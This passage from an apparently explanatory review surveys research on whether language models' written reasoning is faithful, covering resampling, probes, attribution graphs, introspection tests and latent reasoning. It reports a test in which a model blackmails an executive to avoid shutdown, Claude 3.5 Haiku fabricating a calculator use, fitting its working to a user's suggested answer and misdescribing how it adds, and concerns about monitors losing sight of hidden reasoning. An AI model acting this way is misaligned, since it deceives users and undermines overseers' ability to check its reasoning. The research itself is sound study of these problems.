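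Another check alters the model's hidden states while leaving the written steps unchanged. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of two to six invented facts and write down each result. The final answer changed as predicted 88.2 per cent of the time when they replaced a written result with another, and 76.9 per cent of the time when they kept the text and copied in hidden states from a run with the other result. The gap was widest on the shortest chains, at about 20 percentage points.

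They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. But copying hidden states may understate it. Even when they used this method on the original fact in the question, which the model had to use, the answer changed as predicted only 83 per cent of the time, so some of the gap may come from the limits of the method.

### Text the model would not have written

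Another objection is that altered reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so a model might ignore a clumsy insertion and still depend on its own words. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to correct planted errors learned to fix those reliably, but not the errors they tended to make themselves. How a model responds to a planted error may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats its own mistakes.

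Models might also notice the tampering and change their behaviour because of it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open reasoning models could detect such changes. Even when the prompt warned that their reasoning might have been changed, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling whether it had been. They often failed to notice that the entire second half had been deleted.

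When Napa and colleagues told models that one step had changed and asked which, the models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time on one set of questions, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. Models seem unlikely to notice the alterations in most of these tests, but an alteration they fail to report can still affect what they compute.

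Researchers can use resampling to avoid inserting text the model wouldn't have written itself. They delete the reasoning from some point onwards and have the model write it again many times. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with ordinary editing in a test where a model plays an office assistant. The model reads emails revealing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails the executive.

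In a blackmail test, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that might discourage the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other reasoning changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Of the handwritten sentences, 24.5 per cent had no visible effect on the reasoning immediately around them, compared with 11.4 per cent of those the model generated. Inserting text from elsewhere can therefore make a model seem to depend on its reasoning less than it does.

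A resampled sentence often says the same thing as the original, so *Thought Anchors* (2025) counts only replacements that differ in meaning. Macar and colleagues went further and kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Sentences in which the model put its own survival first disappeared after about one to four attempts, and losing them made almost no difference to the final decision. Plans for the blackmail had more effect. In these tests, the sentences about survival seem to have been mostly commentary, though a reader might naturally take them as the motive.

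### Steps that look important and steps that are

Du and colleagues used resampling to test whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They measured the importance of a step by its advantage:

A = Q − V

V is the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from just before the step, and Q is the same probability when it continues from just after. The researchers estimated each from about 50 continuations. In the baker problem, suppose 30 of 50 continuations from just before the second step reach 13, and 47 of 50 from just after it do. The advantage of writing "90 − 38 = 52" is Q − V = 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34.

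One solution to a geometry problem contained two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first, about the problem setup, made no difference. The second, about the coordinates of a point, exposed a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. It is hard to tell from their wording that the second mattered so much more.

Such turning points were rare. With thinking switched off, only about 2 per cent of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote clearly shifted the probability by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these steps by reading the text. The best model scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. The researchers did not test human readers.

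Training the judges for the task helped, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps that the better judges ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were real turning points in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in those with right answers. Obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than good ideas. When the answer was wrong, the turning point was also often the last step, where the model stated its answer, and a judge could learn to guess that step.

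A step with no measured advantage may still be necessary. If all 50 continuations from just before the subtraction reach 13, writing the subtraction does not raise the probability of reaching 13, even though every continuation may include it. Du and colleagues make the same point about a step in evaluating a logical expression. Their measure identifies places where the outcome was still uncertain, so it is most informative for problems that a model sometimes gets wrong.

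### Dependence and faithfulness

All these tests measure whether the answer depends on the text. Faithfulness is separate, because text can affect an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. In the baker problem, the written steps could be faithful or unfaithful, whether or not the answer depends on them.

| | The text describes the computation accurately | The text describes it inaccurately |
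|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the text | The model writes 52, then divides 52 by 4 | The model writes 62 as a private code for 52, then divides 52 by 4 |
| The answer does not depend on the text | The model works out 13 internally by the same three steps, then writes them down | The model remembers 13 from a similar problem, then writes out a calculation |

Macar and colleagues found a more ordinary example than a private code. They took 40 questions on which a professor's opinion in the prompt made a small reasoning model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a response that gave this answer without mentioning the professor. They then deleted the opinion from the prompt, kept the first part of that response's reasoning and had the model finish it 100 times.

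The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, even though the opinion was no longer in the prompt. The increase was usually gradual rather than due to any single sentence. The reasoning would pass a test of dependence, because the written steps were helping to produce the answer, but it would fail a hint test, because it didn't reveal why the model had favoured that answer from the start.

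Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be faithful, much like an ideal think-aloud report from a person. Altering the text can't show whether such a report is accurate, because the answer would stay the same whether or not the report was accurate. Checking it requires evidence about what the model computed internally.

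## Comparing the text with the model's internal states

Researchers can save the hidden states a language model computes while it writes and compare them with the reasoning in its text. Psychologists rarely have a second record like this to check a person's report against. The hidden states are hard to interpret because they are unlabeled numbers. Three tools help researchers interpret them, but each can give misleading results.

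| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden states recorded while the model works | A prediction, such as the answer the model will give | The model may not use the information the probe finds |
| Attribution graph | A prompt and one token of the response | A diagram of the internal features that led to the token | It describes a simplified copy of the model and misses much of the computation |
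| Concept injection | A known activation pattern, added to the hidden states, and a question about what the model notices | The model's reply | The model may react to anything unusual, or invent details |

### Predicting the answer before the text gives it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately from the model. They record hidden states from many responses, pair them with the model's final answers, and train the probe to predict the answer from the states. They can then apply it to a new response at any point in the reasoning.

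In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final choice from part of the reasoning. In the first, forced answering, they cut the reasoning off and made the model choose at once. In the second, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which option, if any, the reasoning model had committed to. If the probe predicts the final choice long before this text monitor does, the hidden states contain information about the choice that the text does not yet show.

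On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance, and for R1 they improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the contrast by how much faster one method's accuracy rose than another's:

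performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A score near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe's accuracy grew. The score would be near 0 even if the probe stayed ahead of the text by a constant amount, so it can be interpreted only alongside the accuracies. The difference between easy and hard questions is much larger for R1 than for GPT-OSS. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the full-sized R1's answer early, but for a version with 1.5 billion parameters its accuracy started near chance.

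One easy question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90 per cent before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Another question was about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's top prediction was the answer that is right for Python 2, until R1 mentioned a difference between the two versions and the prediction changed.

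Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of the first kind performative. It misleads the reader by making the model seem undecided, but the model may still be checking a likely answer, which is useful even when the check confirms it. On easy questions, though, the later text seldom mattered much. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident, and taking the probe's answer, used 68 per cent fewer tokens and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy.

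The probe also helps to interpret second thoughts. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, its confidence in R1's answer stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 per cent in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments reflect real uncertainty, but the difference shows only a tendency. They also found no consistent order between second thoughts and jumps in the probe's prediction. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a jump on MMLU-Redux, while GPT-OSS's second thoughts tended to come before one, and these patterns changed with the number of steps examined.

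### What a probe proves

A successful probe shows that a classifier can predict the answer from the model's hidden states, but not that the model uses that information or that its answer is already fixed. Suppose a model keeps its first guess on 90 of 100 easy questions. A probe that detects only the first guess will predict the final answer 90 per cent of the time, even if further reasoning could have changed the answer to every question.

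A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In Boppana and colleagues' study, simple probes that used one token's hidden state performed near chance. The successful probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far, using learned weights. Researchers who had tried only the simple probes might have concluded that the information was absent.

The information may also come straight from the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a model was given sentences labelled according to its own hidden states and had to label new ones. Earlier researchers had taken success as a sign that models can monitor those states. But a classifier given only the numbers representing the input words, before any layer had processed them, often did as well as the model or better. When the labels still came from hidden states but had no connection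 with the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Forced answering gives partial evidence, because a model that gives the right option when stopped can evidently use what it has computed so far. But if it had been allowed to continue, it might have computed the answer again in another way.

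### Following hidden states through a whole trace

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, looked for signs of unfaithfulness in how hidden states change during a trace. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle-layer hidden state makes a model more likely to write later. They divided each trace into five parts and, for every layer and part, found the words that best distinguished faithful traces from unfaithful ones on the same questions. A simple classifier then judged new traces by how strongly their hidden states pointed towards these words, and how this changed between layers and parts.

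They also converted the written words into the same form to compare the path of the text with that of the hidden states. The two paths were more alike in faithful traces, especially near the end. Hidden states in faithful traces stayed closer to words about the question's context, and words about checking became more prominent later. In unfaithful traces, words about explaining and reporting soon became dominant.

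The classifier's average balanced accuracy over five datasets was 0.749 using the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and 0.737 using those of Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced accuracy gives faithful and unfaithful traces equal weight, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. With Qwen, the classifier's scores ranged from 0.641 on biomedical questions to 0.852 on traces that had followed a misleading hint.

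However, Qwen and Llama did not write most of the traces, many of which came from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of Qwen and Llama as they processed the finished traces, so the hidden states mostly come from a model processing text it did not write. In the hint dataset, a trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint, and a model can detect that acknowledgement in the text without access to the computation that produced it. The method may classify texts well, but it has not been shown to compare a text with the computation behind it.

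### Tracing how a model reached one token

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement model to imitate parts of the original using 30 million features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features promoted or suppressed one another and the next token. They then removed the weaker links and grouped related features by hand.

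Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. It also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked its findings on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered Sacramento. This shows that the model uses the intermediate step, which a probe alone could not show.

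The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the model's computation. The method also holds fixed which earlier tokens the model attends to, so the graphs can't explain why it attended to one part of a prompt instead of another.

### Working made to fit a suggested answer

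Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to compare Haiku's written working with its computation in three cases. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, the step given in its written working.

In the second case, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed.

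In the third case, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the graph, the 0.8 traced back to the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion made no difference to the result.

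In Russo and colleagues' terms, the 0.8 is part of an error of commission, because the text presents a number derived from the answer as a step towards it. A reader could calculate that the cosine is about 0.76 (with the angle in radians), but would not learn where the 0.8 came from. Editing the text might not reveal this either. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 does give 4, so once the model has written 0.8, its final answer could depend on that number even though the model derived it from the answer.

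This is strong evidence that a model can work backwards from a user's answer when it writes out its reasoning, but it comes from a single artificial problem, and the researchers chose the prompt with a clear idea of what they might find. The graph also leaves out the causes of attention, so it doesn't show why Haiku used the user's answer.

### Whether parallel computation can be put into words

Haiku does not add 36 and 59 the way it says it does. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another determines that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its explanation resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson collected, because it is what anyone who had learned addition at school would guess. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain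 addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a different process. Training therefore does not ensure that the model's explanation matches its method.

Barez and colleagues attribute such mismatches to parallel computation. In their view, a model works toward an answer by several routes at once, and a single narrative can follow at most one of them.

The addition example supports the claim that explanations leave things out, but it also shows that describing parallel steps in sequence is not the main difficulty. "I estimated the total at about 92 and separately worked out that it ends in 5" describes both routes in an ordinary sentence, and people often describe simultaneous events one after another. Barez and colleagues ask only that an explanation give the important causes and relate them correctly, not that it list every feature and connection, which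 no readable text could do.

A report can therefore be incomplete and still be accurate at a useful level. Barez and colleagues say something similar about hidden shortcuts, including this one, calling the written reasoning "lossy, not false" and useful if other evidence supports it. That seems too generous to Haiku's explanation. Haiku described carrying the 1, which is a different method from combining a rough total with an exact last digit, not a summary of it. The explanation could still be accurate if the graph missed a part of the model that does carry.

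This matters to someone who wants to predict Haiku's mistakes, because forgetting to carry would give 85, while a bad estimate might just as easily give 105. Someone who only wants to check the sum can use the school method regardless of how Haiku added.

A model may also be unable to describe its method at any level of detail. In an experiment reported in February 2026, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to do four tasks without writing any steps, then asked them for the rules and the reasons behind their answers. One task was an invented board game in which a piece can capture only when it moves off certain squares. The models got better at this game and at chess puzzles, but their explanations did not improve to match, and they often made up rules.

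Both models could sometimes explain how to sort a list of numbers, but they may have guessed, since ascending order is the obvious rule. In a variant of another task, which involved adding numbers from a table, a model often stated the rule correctly, but it had done so about as often before training. When the researchers also trained both models on the board game with written reasoning, the models learned to play it but still could not state the rules correctly, and GPT-OSS-20B kept writing that it did not know them.

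These failures do not prove that the models lacked access to their own methods. The training was very narrow, and the long training on chess moves damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. Larger or more broadly trained models might do better.

### Asking a model what it notices

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2025) used a four-step test to check more directly whether models have access to their internal states.

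1. The experimenter asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its hidden state just before it replies.
2. Subtracting the average hidden state for other words leaves a pattern that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, the prompt tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its mind and asks whether it detects one. Meanwhile, the experimenter adds the bread pattern to its hidden states.
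4. The trial succeeds if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and then identifies it correctly.

The order in the last step matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer from its own text that something had happened, without detecting anything internally.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best layer and strength. None of the Claude models in public use gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. So did models with only general training, which detected injections no more often than they gave false alarms.

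Adding the patterns might simply have made the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes the same control and a second that avoids the problem by asking the model which of several sentences contains the injection.

It is much easier for a model to notice one strong, artificial pattern when told to look for it than to report how it reached an answer. Opus 4.1 did far worse without the explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

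Even successful responses may contain invented details. In one, Opus 4.1 described the injected pattern as overly intense, and Lindsey warns that nothing in the experiment supports such descriptions. In another test, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. Adding the word's pattern to the hidden states before that reply made the model more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it.

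Researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's hidden states, so they have repeated the main test on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 detected injections 38.2 per cent of the time on average across 500 concepts. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and never detected 63. The model gave no false alarms when the prompt numbered the trial from 1 to 10, but it reliably reported a thought about apples when the prompt said "Trial 30".

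*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar results for a Qwen and a Llama model, tested on 821 concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models often named the wrong concept after correctly reporting an injection, which suggests that they can detect a disturbance without identifying the concept.

Models may also be unable to identify where a concept came from. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the hidden states unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's original result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose neither.

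Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test can't distinguish a model that monitors its own states from one that reacts to anything unusual. Lindsey had also suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain the results. Such a mechanism could still warn that something has disturbed the model, but it would not let the model report the steps by which it normally reaches an answer.

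## Other ways to elicit or study reasoning

A model prompted to think aloud uses the text it writes to reach its answer, and people read the same text to find out how the model got there. Researchers have tried to avoid the problems this dual use causes by asking for the report after the answer, making the answer depend more on the text, or taking the reasoning out of the text.

### Asking after the answer

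An experimenter can have a model answer immediately and then ask, in a new message, how it reached the answer. This avoids reactivity, because the question comes too late to change the answer, but it also loses any accuracy that written reasoning would have added.

Asking for the reasoning after the answer also makes the report harder to trust. Like the students in Russo and colleagues' study, a model may be reconstructing a solution, since it can see the question and its own answer and can write a plausible route between them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is an example of such a reconstruction. Hidden states from the first pass may still be available to the model through attention, but an ordinary question does not make it use them.

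Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests a control. The experimenter could ask a second model to explain the first model's answer, and check whether the first model's own explanation contains anything the second could not guess.

The wording of the question can also strongly affect what a model reports. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small single-author study, made 1,620 calls to two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The models estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal, after reading a sentence that gave a figure about three times too high or too low. When prompts asked for anything that "could bias" the estimate, the models named the planted figure 100 per cent of the time if they listed influences before estimating, and 99.4 per cent if they listed them afterwards. When prompts asked only for things that had actually changed the estimate, the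 rates fell to 8.9 and 5.0 per cent.

Both kinds of report may be accurate. A false figure could bias anyone, but it shifted the typical estimate by at least 15 per cent in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question. With the stricter wording, the models named the figure in 10 of the 24 responses where the estimate had moved that far towards it, but in only 15 of the other 336. This suggests they had some information about what had influenced them.

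The evidence is thin, however. In seven of the eight combinations, the typical estimate was the planted figure itself, which a model could detect by comparing its answer with the prompt. The scoring also became stricter when the question did. Under the original scoring, a sample of the later responses named the figure between 42 and 79 per cent of the time, and no more often when the figure had changed the estimate. The wording therefore mattered, but less than the main results suggest. Only AI agents reviewed the study, and its introduction still describes an effect of order that its results contradict.

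Asking about influences also changed the estimates. On average, estimates moved 10.4 per cent towards the planted figure when the models gave only a number, 5.4 per cent when they listed influences first and 3.5 per cent when they listed them last. Even when the list came last, the request was already in the prompt when the models made their estimates. Asking afterwards avoids reactivity only if the model gets no advance notice of the question.

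### Answering subquestions separately

Another approach is to split a question into parts and have the model answer each in a separate call. For example, the earlier question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. One call receives "How old was Tesla when he died?" and returns 86. Another receives "Which element has atomic number 86?" and returns radon. A final call combines the answers.

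The second call does not include the name Tesla, so the model cannot use a shortcut from Tesla to radon. If an experimenter changes the 86 to 79, the second call should return gold. Separating the calls makes later steps depend on the written results of earlier ones. It also keeps a misleading hint in the main question out of the calls that answer the parts.

Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2023 on four sets of questions, comparing it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with answering subquestions in a single text. Separate calls made the final answer more sensitive to missing or corrupted steps and less sensitive to misleading features of the prompt, but kept only part of the accuracy gained from step-by-step reasoning. A call without the full question may leave out information the model needs, and every extra call adds cost.

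Later in 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta used separate calls to check facts. Their model drafted a biography, wrote questions about its claims and answered them without access to the draft, so that it could not copy the draft's mistakes. It then revised the biography. The share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 55.9 to 71.4 per cent. More recent systems, such as the cognitive tools and NeuReasoner described earlier, also use separate calls, but mainly to raise accuracy.

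The choice of subquestions can still mislead. In the hint test about the temple-mound builders, a model that has seen the professor's opinion might ask, "Did the Hohokam grow maize?" The correct answer is yes, which supports the wrong option. Every subanswer could be true and obtained independently, even though the hint had determined which questions the model asked.

### Letting a program produce the answer

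A model can also write its reasoning as computer code or formal logic and leave the last stage to other software. For the baker who makes 6 trays of 15 rolls, sells 38 and packs the rest in fours, it might write:

`rolls_left = 6 * 15 - 38`
`bags = rolls_left / 4`

An interpreter runs the two lines and returns 13. It has no other input, so the answer is guaranteed to depend on the code, whereas experiments that edit written reasoning can only estimate how much the answer depends on it. Using an interpreter also removes arithmetic mistakes.

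Luyu Gao and colleagues measured the gain in 2022 with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 65.6 per cent with written reasoning to 72.0 per cent when the model wrote programs instead. When they replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, accuracy was 23.1 per cent with written reasoning and 61.2 per cent with programs. The model could evidently set up many problems whose arithmetic it could not do. In 2023 Qing Lyu and colleagues extended the approach to planning, family relationships and questions that combine several facts, using a suitable solver for each. Their method beat ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten sets of problems.

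The guarantee begins only once the code exists. Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that the model's translation of the question into code remains opaque, and it can go wrong in several ways:

- The code may describe a different problem. If the baker sells 36 rolls, the program above returns 13.5, although only 13 bags can be full.
- The model may work out the answer internally and write a program that just prints 13. The answer follows from the code, but the code contains no reasoning.
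- The names may mislead. An interpreter would return the same result if the model had called the remaining rolls `rolls_burnt`, so running the code does not check the words a reader relies on.
- A hint may influence the code. A model could choose a formula because it leads to the answer the user suggested, much as Haiku chose a cosine of 0.8.

The method also works only for tasks that people can express formally. A program can calculate the cost of two flats, but it can't choose between them until someone decides how much a quiet street is worth.

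### Reasoning in hidden states

Latent reasoning goes the other way and removes the text. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a system called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It changes what the model receives as input at each step:

ordinary writing: next input = e(x)
Coconut: next input = h

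In the loop below, x is the token the software has just selected, e(x) is the list of numbers that represents it at the bottom layer, and h is the latest hidden state from the top layer.

1. The model processes the question and a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. The software takes the final hidden state and feeds it back as the next input, without selecting a token.
3. The model makes another full pass, which produces a new hidden state. This repeats a fixed number of times.
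4. A second marker returns the model to ordinary writing, and it gives its answer.

Each round adds a sequential step, as writing a token does, but keeps the information that selecting a token would discard.

Hao and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 in stages. They started with fully written solutions, then replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on ProsQA, where a model has to find a path through a network of invented facts.

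| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| The same stages, with no hidden-state loop | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA, but the last row shows that nearly all of this gain came from the staged training. On GSM8K, the loop itself added 12.5 points, but Coconut still scored lower than written reasoning.

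Hao and colleagues argue that a hidden state can keep several next steps open, whereas a written token commits the model to one. In one ProsQA problem, the model first favoured one branch with a probability of 0.33, then gave 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch. It is unclear how general this is. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) cites a later finding that the ability to keep several steps open collapses after fine-tuning.

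Ouali and colleagues also compared Coconut with its successors on GSM8K. CODI (2025) trains a model to match the hidden state that its own written reasoning produces just before the answer. KaVa (2026) trains a model to match the key-value cache from written reasoning. FLaRe, Ouali and colleagues' own system, compresses a written solution into eight lists of 512 numbers and learns to produce such lists for new questions by gradually refining random noise.

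| Method | Accuracy, 1-billion-parameter Llama | Accuracy, 3-billion-parameter Llama | Answers that follow a swapped thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35.0% | 39.2% | Not applicable |
| Coconut | 36.1% | 45.3% | 7.3% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 59.5% | 31.8% |
| KaVa | 56.5% | 65.7% | Not tested |
| FLaRe | 59.1% | 65.2% | 37.3% |
| Written reasoning | 62.5% | 72.4% | 97.2% |

The successors have closed much of the gap, and FLaRe answered 3.9 times as fast as written reasoning in a timing test. But these results come from small models doing school arithmetic, and FLaRe had extra training data that most of its rivals lacked. On a different set of word problems, CODI did better than FLaRe with both Llama models.

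The last column tests whether the answer depends on the latent reasoning. If the baker's trays held 17 rolls instead of 15, the answer would be 16 bags. Ouali and colleagues took a model's hidden thought for such a changed problem, inserted it into the original problem and checked whether the model gave the changed problem's answer. Coconut rarely did, so it was probably getting most of its answers straight from the question. FLaRe's rate rose to 76 per cent among pairs where it could solve both problems. That rate was 91 per cent before the last stage of training, which made FLaRe more accurate but less dependent on the thought.

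The obvious drawback of hidden reasoning is that nobody can read it. FLaRe has a decoder that turns its hidden thoughts back into written solutions, and the decoded text contained all the expected intermediate results in order for 48.6 per cent of questions. But the decoder is itself a language model and can turn a slightly faulty thought into a well-formed solution, so the text may look cleaner than the reasoning it came from.

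A model's behaviour is not always harder to detect without its written reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained small models to follow a hint and tested how well various detectors could tell when the hint had changed an answer. A probe on the hidden states at the answer was the most consistent detector, with or without written reasoning. Written reasoning helped more on mathematics, where the working often did not lead to the copied answer, than on commonsense questions, where many explanations fit the same answer.

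A probe of this kind needs access to the hidden states and labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. Someone reading a chain of thought needs neither, and may notice a problem nobody thought to look for.

Developers may already be moving some reasoning out of the text of large commercial models. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model but made less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Such a model still writes a chain of thought, unlike a fully latent reasoner, but it can do more computation between tokens.

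OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the model must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But depth is only one factor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models also reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

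### Reasoning first and speaking separately

Separating reasoning from what is said aloud is useful in a voice assistant because listeners can't skim a long chain of thought. But if the assistant reasons silently, they may wait many seconds for a reply.

*Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a smaller one to turn it into speech-friendly text. The smaller model receives the reasoning in pieces and decides after each piece whether there is something worth saying. If there is, it writes a short summary for a speech synthesiser to read out. The table gives results with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the reasoning model. SciBench contains university-level science problems, and the word counts come from GSM8K.

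| Method | GSM8K | SciBench | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 |
| Prompted to suit a listener | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 |
| Trained to answer directly in a form that suits a listener | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 |
| Separate reasoning and spoken summaries | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 |

Training a model to answer briefly in plain speech removed much of the text it needed for reasoning. Using a separate summariser kept responses just as short without making the reasoning itself suit a listener. The first summary began after 2.7 seconds when the summariser started before the reasoning finished, and after 8.1 seconds when it waited.

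In Woo and colleagues' work, the spoken reasoning is a summary written afterwards by another model, which can introduce mistakes. With the same reasoning model, accuracy on SciBench fell to 42.1 per cent when the smallest summariser was used, so some summaries evidently gave a wrong answer when the reasoning had reached the right one. Woo and colleagues did not measure how accurately the summaries described the reasoning steps.

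In *Mini-Omni-Reasoner*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a single model alternate between two spoken tokens and eight silent reasoning tokens. The model can start speaking at once, but it may say things it hasn't yet worked out. To discourage this, they checked that the speech in the training examples never stated anything before the reasoning had established it. The model's arithmetic improved, although the paper gives the gain as 19.1 percentage points in one place and 12.4 in another. The spoken tokens are part of the model's input, so they can affect the reasoning that follows.

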